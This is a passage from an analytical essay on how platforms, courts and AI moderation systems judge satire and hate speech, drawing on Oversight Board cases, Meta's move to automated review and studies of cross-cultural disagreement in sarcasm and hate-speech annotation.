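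Under those rules, the humour was part of the violation. Meta's internal guidance counts joking about a person, laughing at them or degrading them as mocking. The post was a joke about spelling, and its author could plausibly have said so, but the joke also required the reader to find the beating funny. It had no other target, such as a landlord or government.

The Board also justified restrictions on this kind of content on the grounds that large amounts of it cause cumulative harm. That is a reason for having the rule, regardless of how this particular post affected its viewers.

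Reviewers can also miss an attack presented as humor. In a later case, a commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" with people represented by monkey emojis, and added laughing emojis. According to the Board, 62 people reported the comment, but Meta's automated systems and human reviewers left it up. Meta reversed its decision after the Board selected the case.

Platforms also remove satire that is easy to recognise. In 2024, Facebook removed an image that put Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates in that year's US election, into the poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber*. TheWrap's *Facebook Oversight Board Unblocks Harris-Walz 'Dumb and Dumber' Meme as Political Satire* explains that Facebook objected to the pair grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes, as the characters do on the original poster. The Washington Examiner's *Meta Oversight Board greenlights 'satirical'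 image of Harris-Walz removed by platform* reports that Meta's Oversight Board called it a "commonplace satirical image" and warned that such removals could restrict political criticism. The image did not attack a protected group, and Facebook had applied a rule to what it showed without recognising what it parodied.

### Whose reading courts adopt

Courts have also had to judge intent in satire, with more time and evidence than platform reviewers have. In *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered a show in which the French comedian Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala invited Robert Faurisson, a well-known Holocaust denier, on stage to receive a mock prize from a man dressed as a concentration camp prisoner. French courts fined the comedian for publicly insulting Jewish people, and he complained that this violated his freedom of expression.

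The European Court rejected the complaint. It considered the scene a display of hatred and antisemitism disguised as an artistic production, and as dangerous as an open attack. The judges relied on their own reading of the whole scene and on how the audience understood it, noting that somebody had shouted that Faurisson was right. They gave little weight to the comedian's own account of what he was doing.

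In *Ward v. Quebec* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four in favour of Mike Ward, a comedian who had mocked a young singer with a disability. The majority asked whether a reasonable person who knew the context would think the jokes incited others to vilify the singer or detest his humanity because of his disability, and whether the jokes were likely to lead to discrimination against him. They decided that this hadn't been shown, and that hurt feelings alone weren't enough.

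Neither court treated the author's private intent as decisive. The Board's majority in the "Two Buttons" case similarly relied on an informed reader's understanding of the meme, even though Facebook's rules were about the user's intent. The comparison has limits, because a court decides whether the state may punish someone or make them pay for a joke, while a platform decides whether to keep hosting it. A court can also hear both sides and watch the whole show.

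### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer may not see the whole post. In January 2025, an Instagram user in Argentina published a protest poem as a carousel, a set of images that viewers swipe through. The second of its eight images suggested that readers might feel unaffected by the government's policies because they weren't gay men, trans women, women, pensioners or students. It used slurs for the first two groups. According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* (2025), nobody had reported the poem, but an automated system flagged the second image and sent it to a reviewer, who couldn't see the other seven. The reviewer judged that it broke the rules, Meta removed it, and another reviewer upheld the decision.

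When the Board took up the case, Meta's policy staff looked at all eight images and restored the missing one. They now thought the poem condemned hostility towards the groups it named. The poem isn't satire, but satire can also depend on how its parts relate. A carousel that quotes a bigot on one image and makes fun of him on the next could be removed by mistake if a reviewer saw only the quotation. Meta didn't let the Board publish what it learned about when reviewers see a full carousel, so outsiders can't tell how common the problem is.

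Even if reviewers had seen everything, they might not have been able to consider intent. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't ask ordinary reviewers to infer what a speaker really means, because that would invite subjectivity, bias and unfair enforcement. Reviewers may consider intent when it is "clear on the face of the content", such as when a user says outright that they denounce a slur. The Board replied that people express their intentions in far less formulaic ways, and it doubted that reviewers have enough authority to consider intent in practice.

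Meta's concern about bias is reasonable, since reviewers who guess at intent may favour people whose politics or background they share. But this approach suits satire badly. Explaining a joke partly spoils it, and an author who leaves it unexplained depends on a reviewer recognising possible satire and passing the post on. Recognising it already takes some of the interpretation that Meta is trying to avoid.

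### Meta's move to AI review

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. People would still oversee the systems and make the highest-risk decisions. Meta's examples of these decisions are appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, so it isn't clear whether a person would review an appeal about a single meme. The company says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang, code words and cultural nuance.

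According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only after it has consistently done better than existing methods. Meta's early published results cover scams, impersonation and adult sexual solicitation. AI caught more than twice as much solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These improvements are useful, but they provide little evidence about satire, where context can reveal that an apparent attack on Methodists is really an attack on a landlord. Context doesn't change whether a login page is fake.

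Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Meta aimed to reach at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the same newspaper's reporting, adds that the new models should handle nuance better than older classifiers, which struggle with satire. But the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If those decisions include mistakes on posts like the Argentine poem, the models may learn them too.

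Meta says that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports employees' complaints to the *Guardian* on 25 November 2026 that the systems have trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. Some teams are down to half or two-thirds of their former size, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected.

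The two accounts are compatible, because an average can improve while a small category gets worse. In this invented example, the AI system makes twice as many mistakes on satire as the human reviewers but 13% fewer overall:

| Mistakes on | Human reviewers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical posts | 20 | 40 |
| All other posts | 980 | 830 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The total would look just as good if the first row were Amharic posts instead. The 13% figure therefore doesn't show whether results for satire, or for any single language, improved or declined.

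What Meta counts as a mistake also matters. Someone has to decide the right answer for each test post, and people may disagree about the right answer for satire. Facebook was still defending its removal of the two-buttons meme when the case reached the Oversight Board. If the company had used its own view at the time as the right answer, a system that removed the meme would have been marked correct.

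Meta's other published figure, for "enforcement precision", is even harder to interpret. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta divides its wrongful removals by everything people posted, most of which nobody would think of removing, whereas precision usually means the share of removals that were correct. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so a rate just under 0.1% could still mean more than 100 million wrongful removals.

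The employees' account also has weaknesses. They spoke anonymously, and Dupré gives no error rates for any language. They may see problems that outsiders can't, but they may also be inclined to notice the system's failures because their colleagues are losing their jobs to it. Meta could settle much of the disagreement by publishing error rates for satire and for each language.

The campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court about an alleged error by Meta's automatic translation tool in the autumn. According to Wallace, the tool had turned a comment calling Lula's opponent a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president". The tool does not moderate content, but a reviewer who relied on its translation would have mistaken an insult for support.

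### What people and models find difficult

If models take over most reviews, it would help to know whether they can recognise the cases that should go to a person. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, looked for a signal of this in how long models reason. The experiment tested hate speech in general, using images made to look like screenshots of social media posts, and didn't vary irony.

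Davidson created 210,000 artificial posts that varied in slurs, swearing, topic, replies, number of likes, and the user's race and gender. Each of 1,854 adults in the United States saw a hate speech policy similar to that of X (formerly Twitter) and 15 random pairs of posts, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, then judged the same pairs. They included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and two small models released in 2026.

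The idea was that choosing between two posts is easier when one is obviously more offensive. If only one contains a racist slur, people can simply pick it. If both contain the same slur, or neither contains one, they have to consider the rest of each post. People did take 31% longer when the posts matched in this way, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning, depending on the model.

For single decisions, the correlation between people's response times and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Reasoning length is therefore a much better guide to which kinds of comparison are difficult than to whether a particular post is difficult.

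The models also agreed less with people when they reasoned at length. Each model made the same choice as the human participant on 51% to 63% of the fifth of pairs where it wrote the most, compared with 75% to 95% of the fifth where it wrote the least. Chance would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell whether other people would have disagreed about the same pairs. There was also no correct answer, so a model that disagreed with the participant wasn't necessarily wrong.

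Davidson and two assistants also read 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. When the posts contained the same slur or none, the summaries more often mentioned the topic (95% versus 78%), the replies and the number of likes. Some included the possibility that a Black user was using a reclaimed slur. A satire exception also requires this sort of context. Davidson acknowledges that the summaries may not describe what produced Gemini's choices.

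Davidson suggests that platforms could use long reasoning as a sign that a post needs human review. This might work for an ambiguous meme without slurs, if the model detects the ambiguity. It could fail for satire that quotes a bigot. In the experiment, a conspicuous slur made the decision quick, and people and models nearly always chose the post with the more offensive word. A model that treats a satirical post the same way could remove it after very little reasoning, so a system that flags long reasoning wouldn't send it for human review.

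## Why people from different cultures judge the same post differently

Two people can disagree about what the spoons post means or about whether it is hateful. If one thinks it mocks a landlord and the other thinks it accuses Methodists of theft, the landlord's message would probably settle the disagreement. But they may agree that the post calls Methodists thieves, and one may consider this ordinary teasing, like a joke about Swiss punctuality, while the other considers it an attack on a religious group. More information about the post may not settle that disagreement, because they differ over what a joke may say about a group.

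Culture can affect both how readers understand a post and whether they find it offensive. A reader from another country may not know the person or event a joke refers to, or may understand the joke but have different ideas about what is offensive. Studies of irony measure disagreement about meaning. Participants in hate speech studies usually say only whether a post is hateful, so their answers don't separate the two effects. Someone who misses an insult and someone who notices it but doesn't mind will both answer "no".

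### Whether a post is ironic

Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, had two Indian linguists relabel American texts that American annotators had already labelled for sarcasm. The texts were 2,278 tweets and 5,854 discussion forum posts, without images. Both linguists were women over 50 with more than 8,000 hours of experience annotating English documents, so weak English is unlikely to explain any difficulties they had.

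On the tweets, the two Indian linguists agreed with each other 86% of the time and with the American labels 80% of the time. Corrected for chance, kappa was 0.69 between the linguists, and 0.52 and 0.51 between each of them and the Americans. The Americans who had labelled the tweets agreed with one another more closely, with an average kappa of 0.81. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy interpret the lower agreement between the linguists as a sign of uncertainty. If so, the linguists were sometimes guessing, and not just applying an Indian idea of sarcasm to American tweets.

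The linguists had to look up Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged woman at the centre of an American dispute about life support, before they could understand a post about how much she must appreciate what politicians did for her. They couldn't tell whether a tweet praising two West Ham footballers was sincere because they didn't know the players, though many Americans would have the same trouble. In another tweet, someone celebrated having to work while the sun was out. The linguists understood the words but, given the heat in India, weren't sure that missing a sunny day was a bad thing. If irony works by echoing an expectation, as the echo theory holds, a reader who doesn't share the expectation may not notice the irony.

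Knowing that they were looking for sarcasm also made the linguists doubt innocent sentences, such as a claim to have the world's best neighbours.

Joshi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the linguists' labels and tested it against the American ones. It was 74% accurate on tweets, compared with 80.5% when trained on American labels, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the annotators' nationality doesn't matter for training, because the classifier performed poorly. Labeling every tweet sincere would have been 78% accurate.

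Two Indian readers are also too few to separate the effect of nationality from that of age, profession or temperament. Both were Indian linguists of the same sex, yet one recognised 67% of the forum posts that the Americans had called sarcastic and the other only 41%.

Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, tried to separate such traits by varying one at a time. They collected 240 tweets in the same way as for *iSarcasm*, this time from 30 British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34. Groups of readers who either shared the writer's background or differed from the writer in some respect then labelled the tweets. The table shows each group's F1 for sarcasm, measured against the writers' own labels. An asterisk marks a score significantly different from that of readers who shared the writer's background.

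| Readers | Tweets by British women | Tweets by American men |
|---|---|---|
| Same background as the author | 0.640 | 0.484 |
| Older (over 45) | 0.548* | 0.523 |
| Other gender | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| Other country (US or UK) | 0.606 | 0.476 |
| Fluent but not native in English | 0.549* | 0.430 |
| Different age, gender and country | 0.526* | 0.404 |

Changing only the reader's country made no significant difference for either group of authors, even though the paper's abstract lists country among the influential traits. American women understood British women's sarcasm almost as well as other British women did. But Britain and the United States share a language and a lot of television, so this is weak evidence about readers in India or China. Each column is also based on only 30 sarcastic tweets.

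Older readers and non-native speakers recognized about as many of the British women's sarcastic tweets as readers similar to the women did, with each group finding 62% to 63%. But they more often saw sarcasm where none was meant. Of the tweets they labeled sarcastic, 48% to 49% were intended that way, compared with 65% for readers similar to the women. A moderator who makes this mistake could excuse a sincere insult as a joke, or read a sincere compliment to a minority as mockery.

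In a second round, readers opened each tweet on Twitter and could look at the author's profile and other tweets. With this context, non-native speakers no longer did significantly worse than readers with the author's background. Older readers of the British women's tweets still did significantly worse, with an F1 of 0.540 against 0.640 for readers with the author's background. Context can therefore remove some disagreements about meaning, but the difference between the younger and older British women came from something that wasn't on the profiles.

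### Five kinds of English and nine languages

Two later datasets compare more nationalities. Both contain only text and are labelled for irony but not for hate speech. For *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) hired 76 annotators from Australia, Britain, India, Ireland and the United States, and kept the 74 who passed the attention checks. They judged 3,000 Twitter and Reddit replies from the same five countries, each shown below the post it answered. Annotators saw replies from all five countries. About five people judged each reply, and at least one dissented on two-thirds of them.

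The Indian annotators agreed with the majority label less than the Irish annotators, with an average kappa of 0.41 against 0.50. With about 15 people in each group, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). The recruitment platform had no annotators living in India, so all the Indians in the study lived abroad. They may have been more used to foreign humour than most people in India, in which case the study would understate the difference.

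Frenda and colleagues also trained a separate model on the labels from each nationality and each generation, and compared the models' predictions. Models for different nationalities agreed on 88% to 97% of replies, and models for different generations on 71% to 87%. The 71% figure involves baby boomers, and the study had three of them. Without them, the range for generations is 79% to 87%, still lower than for nationalities.

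In *MultiPICo*, Casola, Frenda and colleagues (2024) extended this work to 18,778 exchanges in nine languages, with 506 annotators. They used a polarisation index to measure how far a reply divided groups of annotators. To calculate it, they multiplied the agreement within each group by the disagreement among all annotators, then averaged the results over the groups. The index is 0 if everybody agrees, and 1 if each group is unanimous but the groups split evenly against each other. In one exchange, somebody curses Zeus for making them mortal and somebody else replies that they do the same every morning. Two women said the reply wasn't ironic and two men said it was, so its index for gender is 1.

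Four people can split this way by chance, so Casola and colleagues also divided the annotators at random into groups of the same sizes and recalculated the index. The next table shows how much higher the average index was for real groups than for random ones in the five languages where they compared nationalities.

| Language | Grouped by nationality | Grouped by generation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1% | 16.9% |
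| French | 19.5% | 12.2% |
| German | 3.7% | 12.1% |
| Portuguese | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| Spanish | 4.0% | 12.3% |

In English, the polarisation index was 0.26 for groups based on nationality and 0.25 for random groups, so chance alone would produce nearly all the apparent polarisation between nationalities. Nationality mattered more between the French and Canadians, and between the Portuguese and Brazilians, than it did in English. Generation mattered more than nationality in every language except French. Each comparison is between people who share a language, so these results can't show how differently, say, Germans and Mexicans perceive irony.

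Nationality may matter more when the irony is local. Indian annotators' polarisation against everybody else averaged 0.50 on Indian replies that most of them considered ironic, and between 0.35 and 0.39 on those from the other four countries. This is consistent with Indians recognising local jokes that foreigners missed. But the pattern didn't hold for Irish annotators, who stood out more on Australian replies (0.44) than on Irish ones (0.36).

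More recent data won't necessarily answer the question. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition to train models that learn from annotators' disagreements. It reuses MultiPICo alongside a set of 7,036 English exchanges, which a pool of 872 annotators rated for sarcasm on a six-point scale. This second set has far more annotators than the two Joshi and colleagues had, but it records only its annotators' age and gender, so researchers can't use it to compare nationalities.

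### Whether a post is hateful

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 text-only English posts that covers hate speech in general. The dataset combines 980 posts from an earlier, mostly American collection with 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five annotators from each of these four countries and five from the United States judged every post, and the majority judgment in each country became its label.

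All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Four agreed on another 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. On average, a pair of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

One of the disputed posts is a joke that "they" planted trees in Harlem to provide free public transport. To understand it, a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York and recognise an old racist comparison of Black people to monkeys. Most annotators in four countries called the post hateful, but most of the South Africans didn't. The labels don't show whether they missed the reference or understood it and weren't bothered. Missing the reference seems more likely, since about three-quarters of the study's South African annotators were Black.

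Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts to find out why people from different countries disagreed, and assigned each post a likely reason from an existing list. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics, swearing, and missing information in the post. The researchers suggest that sensitivity to sarcasm varies between cultures and that people may not recognise sarcasm about another country's affairs.

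This is the most direct evidence that sarcasm contributes to cross-cultural disagreement about hate speech, but it is weaker than it first appears. The researchers inferred reasons from the posts instead of asking the annotators for their reasons. Before discussing the posts, the researchers often disagreed with each other about those reasons (kappa = 0.56). They also examined only disputed posts. If sarcasm were just as common among the 888 posts that all the countries agreed on, it would be a feature of online comments rather than a cause of disagreement. Coding a sample of undisputed posts in the same way would test this.

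The team asked annotators to consider how people of their nationality would think about each post, which may also have affected the results. Someone who isn't personally offended might answer "hateful" on behalf of more sensitive compatriots, or the reverse, so the labels partly reflect people's beliefs about their own country. The team also recruited annotators through one platform in Australia, Britain and South Africa, another in the United States and a third in Singapore. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from those of other countries, and some of that difference could be due to the platform.

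Lee and colleagues also report that countries agreed less when their cultures were further apart on an index of national cultural distance (r = −0.66 across the ten pairs of countries). This result depends heavily on Singapore, whose four pairs have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, while the other six pairs are all below 0.5. Of the other four countries, South Africa is the closest to Singapore on this index, yet Singapore agreed with it least.

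### The same memes in five countries

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) ran a similar study with memes in *Multi3Hate*. They machine-translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations. Then 445 annotators in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China judged the memes in their own languages. At least five people in each country saw each meme, and the majority decided whether it counted as hate speech. The study doesn't record which memes are ironic.

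The five countries agreed unanimously on 44% of the memes. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% on average, from 78% for the United States and Germany down to 67% for the United States and India. Americans called 51% of the memes hateful, fewer than any other nationality, and the Chinese called 63% hateful. (The AI models that the team tested on these memes usually matched the American labels best.)

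One meme has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators considered it hateful. On New Year's Eve 2015, people in Cologne reported hundreds of sexual offences, which set off an argument about Germany's refugee policy. Readers who remember this can see an accusation in the caption, while others may think it is about a party. The annotators could easily have disagreed about what the caption means, though the data records this as a disagreement about hatefulness.

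Agreement also varied by topic. Pairs of countries agreed on 78% of memes about religion and 77% of those about ethnicity, but on only 61% of memes about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on just eight of the 19 memes about transgender people (42%), though the small sample makes that low figure less meaningful.

Indian annotators called 60% of the memes hateful, nine percentage points more than American annotators did. The two countries disagreed on 33% of the memes, which means about 21% were hateful only to the Indian majority and about 12% only to the American majority. The Indian annotators therefore weren't simply stricter, and a platform couldn't reconcile the two countries' judgments by setting a higher threshold in one of them.

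### How much of this is culture

Countries would sometimes disagree even if culture had no effect, because each country's label comes from the votes of a few people. If 70% of people everywhere would call a certain meme hateful, a panel of five will have a majority for "hateful" 84% of the time. Two such panels will disagree 27% of the time, and five panels will be unanimous only 41% of the time. A low rate of full consensus is therefore not by itself evidence of cultural differences.

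CREHate and Multi3Hate both estimated how much disagreement to expect if annotators were not grouped by country. For each post or meme, they pooled the annotations from all five countries, drew two random groups of five, and checked whether the groups' majorities agreed. CREHate repeated this 100,000 times and Multi3Hate 30,000 times.

| Agreement between | CREHate (text) | Multi3Hate (memes) |
|---|---|---|
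| Two randomly mixed groups | 81% | 79% |
| An average pair of countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| The pair that agreed most | 83.7% (Australia and Britain) | 78% (US and Germany) |
| The pair that agreed least | 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) | 67% (US and India) |

Groups from the United States and India disagreed on 33% of the memes, about 12 points more than the 21% or so for randomly mixed groups. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because the agreement rate between random groups had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. The average pair of countries disagreed on about 26% of the memes, about 5 points more than random groups. Germany's agreement with Mexico, the United States and China was not significantly lower than that of random groups.

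The excess disagreement between countries is smaller in CREHate. The average pair of countries disagreed about 2 points more often than random groups did, and Singapore and South Africa disagreed about 7 points more often. Australia and Britain agreed more often than random groups did, presumably because the random groups included Singaporeans and South Africans. We can't conclude that memes divide countries more than text does, because the studies used different countries and only Multi3Hate used different languages.

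The other 21 points can also include disagreement between nationalities, so it would be wrong to call them noise. Suppose every American considers a meme harmless and every Indian considers it hateful. If we draw groups of five at random from a large crowd that is half American and half Indian, each group's majority will depend on who happens to be in it, and two groups will agree only half the time. This disagreement is entirely national, but the random-group test counts it as part of the baseline. In this respect, 12 points is probably an underestimate of how much nationality matters.

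A better baseline would be the agreement between two separate panels from the same country. Five annotators per country are too few for this, since it would take at least ten.

The 12-point figure could also be an overestimate because the Indian annotators agreed less with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40) than the American annotators did (0.47). When a panel is divided, replacing one or two members can change its majority, so its labels will match other countries' labels less often even if average opinion is the same everywhere.

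The 12 points also include the effects of any other differences between the panels. Indians judged Hindi captions and Americans judged English ones, so a translation that was slightly ruder or milder than the original would look like a cultural difference. Country is also a crude stand-in for culture, especially in a country as diverse as India, and 94% of the Indian annotators had a university degree.

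The choice of memes also limits the results. They all came from one mainly English-language website, so none began as a Hindi or Chinese joke. Two English speakers removed captions that contained wordplay, because puns translate badly. That was sensible for a study with parallel translations, but it removed jokes that people from different language communities are especially likely to understand differently. Bui and colleagues also selected the memes so that the first two people to look at them had disagreed about roughly a fifth, so agreement on ordinary memes could be higher.

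### The reasons people give

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India why they thought panels from the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. All seven spoke Hindi and English, and each had been born in one country and lived in the other. They looked at the memes and wrote down their explanations, which the researchers then sorted into themes.

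| Theme | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity about minorities, or social norms and values | 53.6% |
| Historical and political context, or stereotypes unknown in one country | 31% |
| Unclear whether the meme fits the definition of hate speech | 10.3% |
| Translation errors | 5.2% |

Some of these explanations are about whether viewers would understand the meme. One meme used a stereotype about Asians that an annotator said doesn't exist in India, so an Indian viewer might not see what the joke was claiming. In two other cases, viewers in both countries could understand the meme the same way and still disagree about whether it was hateful. An annotator wrote that one meme would come across in America as mocking an immigrant or a person of colour, but that brown people aren't a marginalised group in India. Another explained that a meme insulted a father, who in India is the head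 of the family and may discipline his children, whereas American parents have to follow society's rules about how to treat theirs.

The small share of translation errors suggests that mistranslation accounts for little of the gap between the two countries. Bui and colleagues also conclude that about 85% of the explanations, those in the first two rows, probably reflect cultural differences. This is hard to reconcile with the random-group test, in which only about a third of the disagreement exceeded the baseline. The baseline includes some cultural disagreement, which may account for part of the discrepancy. But the seven annotators also knew that the American and Indian labels differed and were asked to explain why. People who know two cultures well can probably think of a cultural reason for almost any difference between them, including one caused by a single Indian annotator's mood that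 day. To test this, researchers could present labels from two randomly mixed groups as American and Indian and see how often people still offered a cultural explanation.

For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) measured the moral values of 4,309 people in 21 countries and asked them how offensive they found various texts. This let the researchers look for reasons without relying on people's own explanations. The study concerned offensive language in general, not irony or memes. People in different regions differed considerably in what they found offensive. Two values, care (concern about the suffering of others) and purity (concern about physical or spiritual contamination), accounted for part of the difference. For example, the Iraqi joke about the beaten wife would offend mainly against care, and an obscene joke about a shrine mainly against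 purity.

In statistical terms, these values are mediators. If people in one country find a text more offensive than people in another, and also care more about purity on average, we can compare people from the two countries who care about purity equally. If the difference between them is smaller, purity accounts for some of the original gap. A survey like this can't establish that the values cause the judgments, because people who are easily offended for some other reason might also say that purity matters to them.

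If moral values shape these judgments, nationality is only a rough guide to what someone will find hateful, because people in the same country can hold very different values. A devout Mexican and a devout Indian might agree on whether jokes about a shrine are hateful more often than either would with a secular neighbour. A platform that hired only young graduates as reviewers could still miss much of this variation, even if it hired them from every country.

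## Turning disagreement into one decision

Reviewers may disagree about a post, but a platform still has to leave it up or take it down. Researchers have proposed four ways to turn many judgments into one decision. A platform can take a majority vote, give annotators a written rule to apply, train a model to predict how different people would judge the post, or choose a jury and count only the jurors' votes.

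The same judgments can produce different verdicts depending on the method used to combine them. In this invented example, 50 annotators in three countries see the spoons post ("Do rent to Methodists. Nobody needs that many spoons") without the landlord's message.

| | Annotators | Call it hateful | Methodists among them | Methodists who call it hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 30 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
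| Ireland | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| New Zealand | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 23 | 10 | 9 |

If the platform pools the votes, 46% are for "hateful" and the post stays up. If each country's majority counts as one vote, Ireland and New Zealand outvote Canada and the post comes down. It also comes down if Methodists get half the total weight. Nine in ten Methodists called it hateful, compared with 35% of the other annotators, and those shares average 62.5%.

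All of these weightings need defending. Pooling gives Canadians 60% of the weight just because the platform recruited 30 of its 50 annotators in Canada. One vote per country gives ten Irish annotators as much weight as 30 Canadians. Methodists make up 20% of the annotators, and the post comes down if they get more than about 27% of the weight, so somebody has to decide whether they should get that much.

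### Majority vote

With a pooled majority vote, the dataset labels the spoons post "not hateful", and a model learns to reproduce that label. It outputs one verdict, or one score for how likely the post is to be hateful. Even if the model is trained on all 50 votes, the 23 annotators who disagreed may still have no influence on its answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that gives a single answer makes the fewest errors by siding with the largest group.

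Majority voting is easy, and it stops one careless annotator from spoiling a label. But Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) that the resulting labels can contradict each other. Suppose one joke about Methodists goes to two strict annotators and a lenient one, and a nearly identical joke goes to two lenient annotators and a strict one. The vote will label the first joke hateful and the second harmless, and the model will be trained on both labels.

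Ties also need a rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses hate speech data in African languages where four annotators sometimes split two to two. The dataset's creators gave the "hate" label priority in these ties, which may be sensible but isn't a majority decision.

Gordon and colleagues measured how well a standard classifier, trained on combined ratings, predicted individual annotators' ratings. Annotators rated the toxicity of social media comments from 0 to 4, so the study covered abusive text in general, not irony or images. The classifier's predictions were off by an average of 0.87 points for White annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. On average, 74% of a comment's annotators were White.

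### A written rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to collect labels. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own opinions, which researchers need if they want to know what people find hateful. Prescriptive annotation asks people to apply somebody else's rule, whether or not they agree with it, and a company needs this kind if it wants a model to enforce its policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive guidelines for moderation systems.

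Much as under majority vote, the model trains on one label per post and gives one verdict. But the label now records whether the post breaks the rule, and a disagreement between annotators points to a mistake by an annotator or in the wording of the rule.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much a rule helps by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. They all labelled the same 200 tweets, which came from a general hate speech dataset and weren't chosen for irony.

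| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no real difference, and annotators who received it seem to have followed their own opinions. In the cross-country CREHate study, annotators had a definition and some examples but were answering for their compatriots, so they were probably closer to the first two groups than to the third. Detailed guidelines might remove much of the disagreement between countries. Repeating Röttger and colleagues' experiment in several countries would test this.

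For the spoons post, a rule might forbid saying or implying that members of a religion are dishonest. The Canadians who saw the post as mild teasing would instead have to decide whether it implies that Methodists steal. Most would probably say it does, and the post would come down. If the rule covered only explicit accusations, the same people would have to leave it up. Under either rule, the decision depends much more on the rule writer's opinions than on what the annotators think about teasing Methodists.

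At least those opinions are in writing, so users can read the rule and argue with it, which they can't do with the unstated preferences of 50 annotators. Röttger and colleagues warn, however, that people who write a rule may overlook minorities they don't involve. They also accept that no guidelines cover every case. Sarcasm is likely to expose the gaps, because annotators can know what counts as an attack and still not know whether the target is Methodists or a landlord.

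### Predicting who will object

The perspectivist approach keeps the disagreement in the data. In one version, the model learns to predict the spread of labels, so the right output for the spoons post is 46% "hateful". Researchers call this a soft label. In the other, the model learns to predict how a particular person or group would label a post, and the right output might be 33% for Canadians, 70% for Irish people and 90% for Methodists.

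Researchers can train the second version in several ways. They can build a separate model for each group, or one model that processes the text once and then has a separate final layer for each group. They can also add a tag to the text that specifies whose label to predict.

Lee and colleagues tried country tags in an early version of the CREHate study, which had 980 posts. They took seven small language models that they had already trained on an older, mostly American dataset and trained them further on the new labels. Each post appeared five times, each time with a different country code in front and that country's label as the answer. In the best case, a model matched a country's label on 82.5% of posts, up 5.97 percentage points from 76.5%. The average gain over all seven models and five countries was 2.8 points, or five to six posts in a test set of about 196.

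The 2023 work also includes gains of up to 8.2%, but these are in macro-F1, a different measure, and some scores fell. The later version has no comparable figure because Lee and colleagues added 600 posts and tested large language models instead of the tagged classifiers.

These gains may have little to do with culture. The tagged models had extra training on hate speech labels, while the models they were compared with had been trained on an older dataset labelled for offensiveness. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on all five countries' labels without tags. The average gain was also smaller on Singapore's labels (2.1 points) than on American ones (3.7). If the tags were teaching the models about cultural differences, we might expect the largest gains for Singapore, whose labels tended to differ most from the others. The tags did have a practical advantage, since one tagged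 model usually did about as well as five separate ones.

Belay and colleagues grouped annotators by how often they agreed with one another rather than by nationality, so the method requires no information about who the annotators are. On hate speech data in 13 languages, again not limited to sarcasm or irony, models with a separate output for each group reached an average macro-F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for models trained on majority labels.

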